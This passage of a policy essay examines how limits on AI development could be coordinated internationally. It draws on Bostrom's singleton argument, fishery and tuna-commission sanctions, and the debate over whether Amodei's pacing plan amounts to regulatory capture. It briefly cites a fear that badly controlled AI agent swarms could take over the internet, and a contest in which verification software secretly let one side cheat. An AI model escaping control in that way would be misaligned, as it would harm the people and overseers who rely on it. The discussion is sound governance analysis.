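A research ban faces serious objections. Researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and few governments would open their classified programmes to a rival. Deciding which research to forbid is also hard. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, and a ban would need a clearer definition than an audit does, because people could be punished for violating it. A broad ban would also stop work that makes AI cheaper or safer. And if AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers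 achieves little.

Capping the compute used for research is a milder way to slow algorithmic progress. It would slow both human researchers and AI systems doing research, because both need chips to test their ideas. Lifland prefers a cap to delaying only the large training runs. During such a delay, a company would keep improving its methods and build up what he calls a "software overhang". Once it was allowed to train, its model could leap ahead, and in the meantime a rival could steal the improvements. Auditors wouldn't need to interview researchers to enforce the cap, but it would slow only the companies whose chips they could see.

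## Must one authority cover everyone, and who restrains it?

A country that caps its own companies' AI research may lose ground to countries that don't. Nick Bostrom thinks the same problem defeats any rule against ruthlessness that puts those who follow it at a disadvantage, unless the rule covers every competitor. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, can control where competition leads.

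### Why a local rule may not last

Bostrom starts with a local power, such as a country, that taxes its ruthless users so that its careful ones can thrive. The tax works inside the country, but unless it also happens to maximize output, the country grows more slowly than rivals that tax nobody. Suppose the taxed country grows by 9% a period and an untaxed neighbour grows by 10%. If each starts with half of their combined wealth, the taxed country has 29% of it after 100 periods and 1% after 500.

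The government may foresee this and repeal the tax long before then. An authority over both countries could stop them from undercutting each other, but if that authority has rivals, the same contest begins between it and them, and ends only when one authority covers everyone.

Bostrom's exception for rules that maximize output covers many rules, because many races are wasteful. A country that ends them may outgrow its neighbours, much as the Chignik cooperative made its salmon fishery more profitable. The argument applies to restraints that reduce output, such as leisure, or safety measures that lose more output than they save.

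Bostrom's conclusion is also less drastic than it sounds, because he defines a singleton very broadly. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he requires only that it can prevent threats to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic. A moral code whose followers favour one another would also qualify, provided that enough people follow it and can check on each other to make joining worthwhile for outsiders. Elsewhere he also counts a stable alliance of leading powers.

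The claim that only a singleton can solve global coordination problems is nearly true by definition if any lasting arrangement that solves them counts as a singleton. Such an arrangement still has to meet two demanding conditions: it must include everyone who could outgrow it, and it must last. A fishery needs much less, since its authority has to cover only the boats that can reach the stock.

### When outsiders can't take what insiders hold

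Slow growth is fatal to a group only if faster rivals can use their lead to take what it has. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. He argues that a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could prevent this. If defence is strong enough, a careful group can safely grow more slowly than its rivals.

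His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them, but this protection weakened once ships improved.

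Defence also doesn't protect resources that nobody holds yet, such as unclaimed space or fish on the high seas. A coastal state with a navy can guard the fish within 200 miles of its shore, but nearly two thirds of the ocean lies beyond any state's 200-mile limit.

A third limit came up in the comments on Carlsmith's talk, where one reader mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical disaster that would spread through space and destroy everything in its path. If a small group could set it off, guarding their own borders would not protect careful groups, so policing would have to extend everywhere. AI may be a milder case. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly controlled agents could take over the entire internet, and a country with no such agents of its own would suffer too.

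Assadi turns his three conditions into a rough calculation by multiplying the chance of no world government, the chance of no strong coordination in that case, and the chance of no strong defence if both are missing. If each chance is one half, the result is 12.5%. To get below 1% with three equal chances, each has to be under about 22%.

The inputs are guesses, and the result is a minimum only if competition always decides the future when all three conditions are absent. Still, it shows that a person can be fairly hopeful without thinking a world government is likely, because moderate confidence in each of the three conditions is enough.

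### Making it costly to stay outside

A coalition that can't govern outsiders may still be able to penalize them. In the growth example, its members grow by 9% and an outsider by 10%. If losing access to the members' markets reduces the outsider's growth by more than one percentage point, it no longer gains an advantage by staying out. Sanctions also hurt the members. If the members lose half a point of growth, the sanctions have to reduce the outsider's growth by more than one and a half points.

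In the 1990s, ships registered in Belize, Honduras and Panama were catching bluefin outside the limits set by the international commission that manages Atlantic tuna. In 1996 the commission told its members to stop importing bluefin from all three countries. Japan, a member, bought most of the world's bluefin, so the ban was a serious threat. Panama joined the commission in 1998, and the other two later. But some owners registered their ships in another country, and tuna commissions now also keep blacklists of individual ships.

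Members can be as ruthless as outsiders. In 2007, the commission's scientists estimated that fleets in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean had caught about 61,000 tonnes of bluefin against a limit of 29,500. The stock recovered after the commission cut the limit by more than half and tightened enforcement. The commission's trade bans against outsiders could not have saved the stock by themselves.

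Under the Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, a foreign fishing ship has to ask permission before it enters a member's port. If officials have good evidence of illegal fishing, they can keep the ship out, or refuse to let it land fish or refuel, without help from the country where it is registered. About 80 parties had joined by 2025, counting the European Union as one. The agreement's effect on illegal fishing is hard to measure because nobody has good records of illegal catches. A ship that one port turns away can try a country outside the agreement or a port with lax inspectors.

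Assadi's example of successful coordination is the campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. But the campaign had unusual advantages, since few companies made CFCs and substitutes became available.

In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI. An international body would certify countries that enforce its standards, and members would refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or import goods made with their AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further and let members act directly against a dangerous AI project in a country that hadn't joined. Because so few companies make advanced chips, a coalition that included their home countries would have more power over outsiders than a tuna commission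 has. The coalition would lose some of that power as better algorithms reduced the number of chips outsiders needed.

Coalitions can also offer rewards. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear power and withholds that help from countries it finds are trying to build weapons. Assadi also discusses having each member put down a large deposit, which it loses if it cheats. If cheating is worth 10 and the chance of detection is one half, a deposit of more than 20 deters it. But somebody has to hold the money and decide who has cheated, which again creates an authority that members have to trust.

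A neutral machine might not solve this. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear warhead-checking software that looked innocent but would secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead.

### When the authority is the danger

An authority becomes harder to restrain as it gets better at stopping ruthless competitors. Bostrom worries that if a singleton, a single authority over everyone, goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. When one of many countries is badly run, its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and reformers can point to better places, but a singleton has no neighbours. Better surveillance would make limits easier to enforce, but Bostrom notes that it could also make a bad singleton permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian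 state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even keep it in power.

Carlsmith compares trying to prevent dangerous competitors with the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He lists stagnation, incompetence and "the vices of guilds and monopolies" among the likely results. He warns that people who call for more control usually picture their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. He still favours limits on locust-like agents, and he largely agreed when a questioner said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism.

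Even an authority that is far from tyrannical can do harm if the people it regulates gain control of it. Suppose a fish stock can safely bear a catch of 80 tonnes, and the price per tonne is 100 minus the number of tonnes landed. A catch of 80 tonnes would sell for 20 a tonne, or 1,600 in all, while a catch of 50 tonnes would sell for 50 a tonne, or 2,500 in all. Quota holders who controlled the cap would choose 50 tonnes, even if fishing cost nothing, and could describe their choice as caution. The lower cap would benefit the fish stock, but buyers would get less fish and pay more per tonne.

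### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

When a leading company asks for limits on its industry, critics usually suspect regulatory capture. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025 and made the same charge against Amodei's pacing plan in December 2026. In September, Sacks wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and he preferred product liability to a system of official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

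Critics who want regulation share some of the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His concern applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere leader can still propose rules that suit his company.

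Amodei answers, in part, that Anthropic has long supported regulation and has given up revenue and some of its lead for safety. He also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it is also what Karpf complains about, because the leading company has the most advantage to keep.

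The details of the plan are better evidence than anybody's motives. Some of those details would clearly help the leading companies. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones, and export controls on chips hold back Chinese competitors.

Other proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws than Congress, and that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. The power to block a model whose abilities have outgrown its safeguards would also affect the most advanced companies first. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the combined result as close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Such a licence becomes a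 barrier to newcomers if the agency accepts only the safety methods that the leaders already use.

On the evidence so far, it goes too far to call the plan an attempt at capture, but it is reasonable to warn that it could turn out that way. Much depends on who writes the final text. In the autumn, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a first draft becomes the starting point for bargaining, and that this one was a bad one. Anthropic isn't close to controlling the outcome. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a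 chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside the company.

Sacks's alternative, a liability rule, has the advantage of giving no official the power to choose who may compete. It also charges companies for the harm they do, so careful ones pay less. The EU's strict liability rules, which Constantin compares with Sacks's proposal, start on 9 December 2026. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If one worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability and add regulation, which seems right for harms on that scale.

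### Safeguards and their costs

Dividing an authority's powers can restrain it. In Alaska's halibut fishery, a treaty commission set the total catch while an American council worked out the quotas, so owners fighting over shares couldn't negotiate the total at the same time. But separate bodies can also block each other. For example, the Secretary of Commerce rejected the council's 1983 ban on newcomers.

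For AI, one agency could set the limit, another could decide which models exceed it, and courts could hear appeals. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process when they block models, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. That would improve on the present situation, in which officials have already used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models.

Outside audits help only if somebody acts on the findings. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies in the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection by giving an agency the power to stop a training run. OpenAI's proposal from the same day names no enforcer, as Parekh notes. The agency needs auditing too. If it published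 its test results and reasons, outsiders could see whether it treats the leading companies more gently than the rest.

A cap can also leave room for newcomers. If a regulator takes back 5% of every quota each year and gives it to new users, the original holders have about 60% of the total after ten years. They could buy back the rest unless the rules limited sales. The newcomers also may not be more careful than the users they replace.

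Expiry dates conflict most directly with Bostrom's argument. An authority that loses its powers after ten years can't become a permanent tyranny, but it also can't prevent ruthless competition for good. That limitation matters less for pacing AI, which is meant to gain time for safety work, than for controlling evolution over millions of years.

The law also has to settle what happens to a limit if the parties can't agree to renew it. If the limit lapses by default, as New START's did, anyone who expects to win the race can wait for it to expire. American fishing quota permits continue by default, so the users they protect can keep that protection by waiting.
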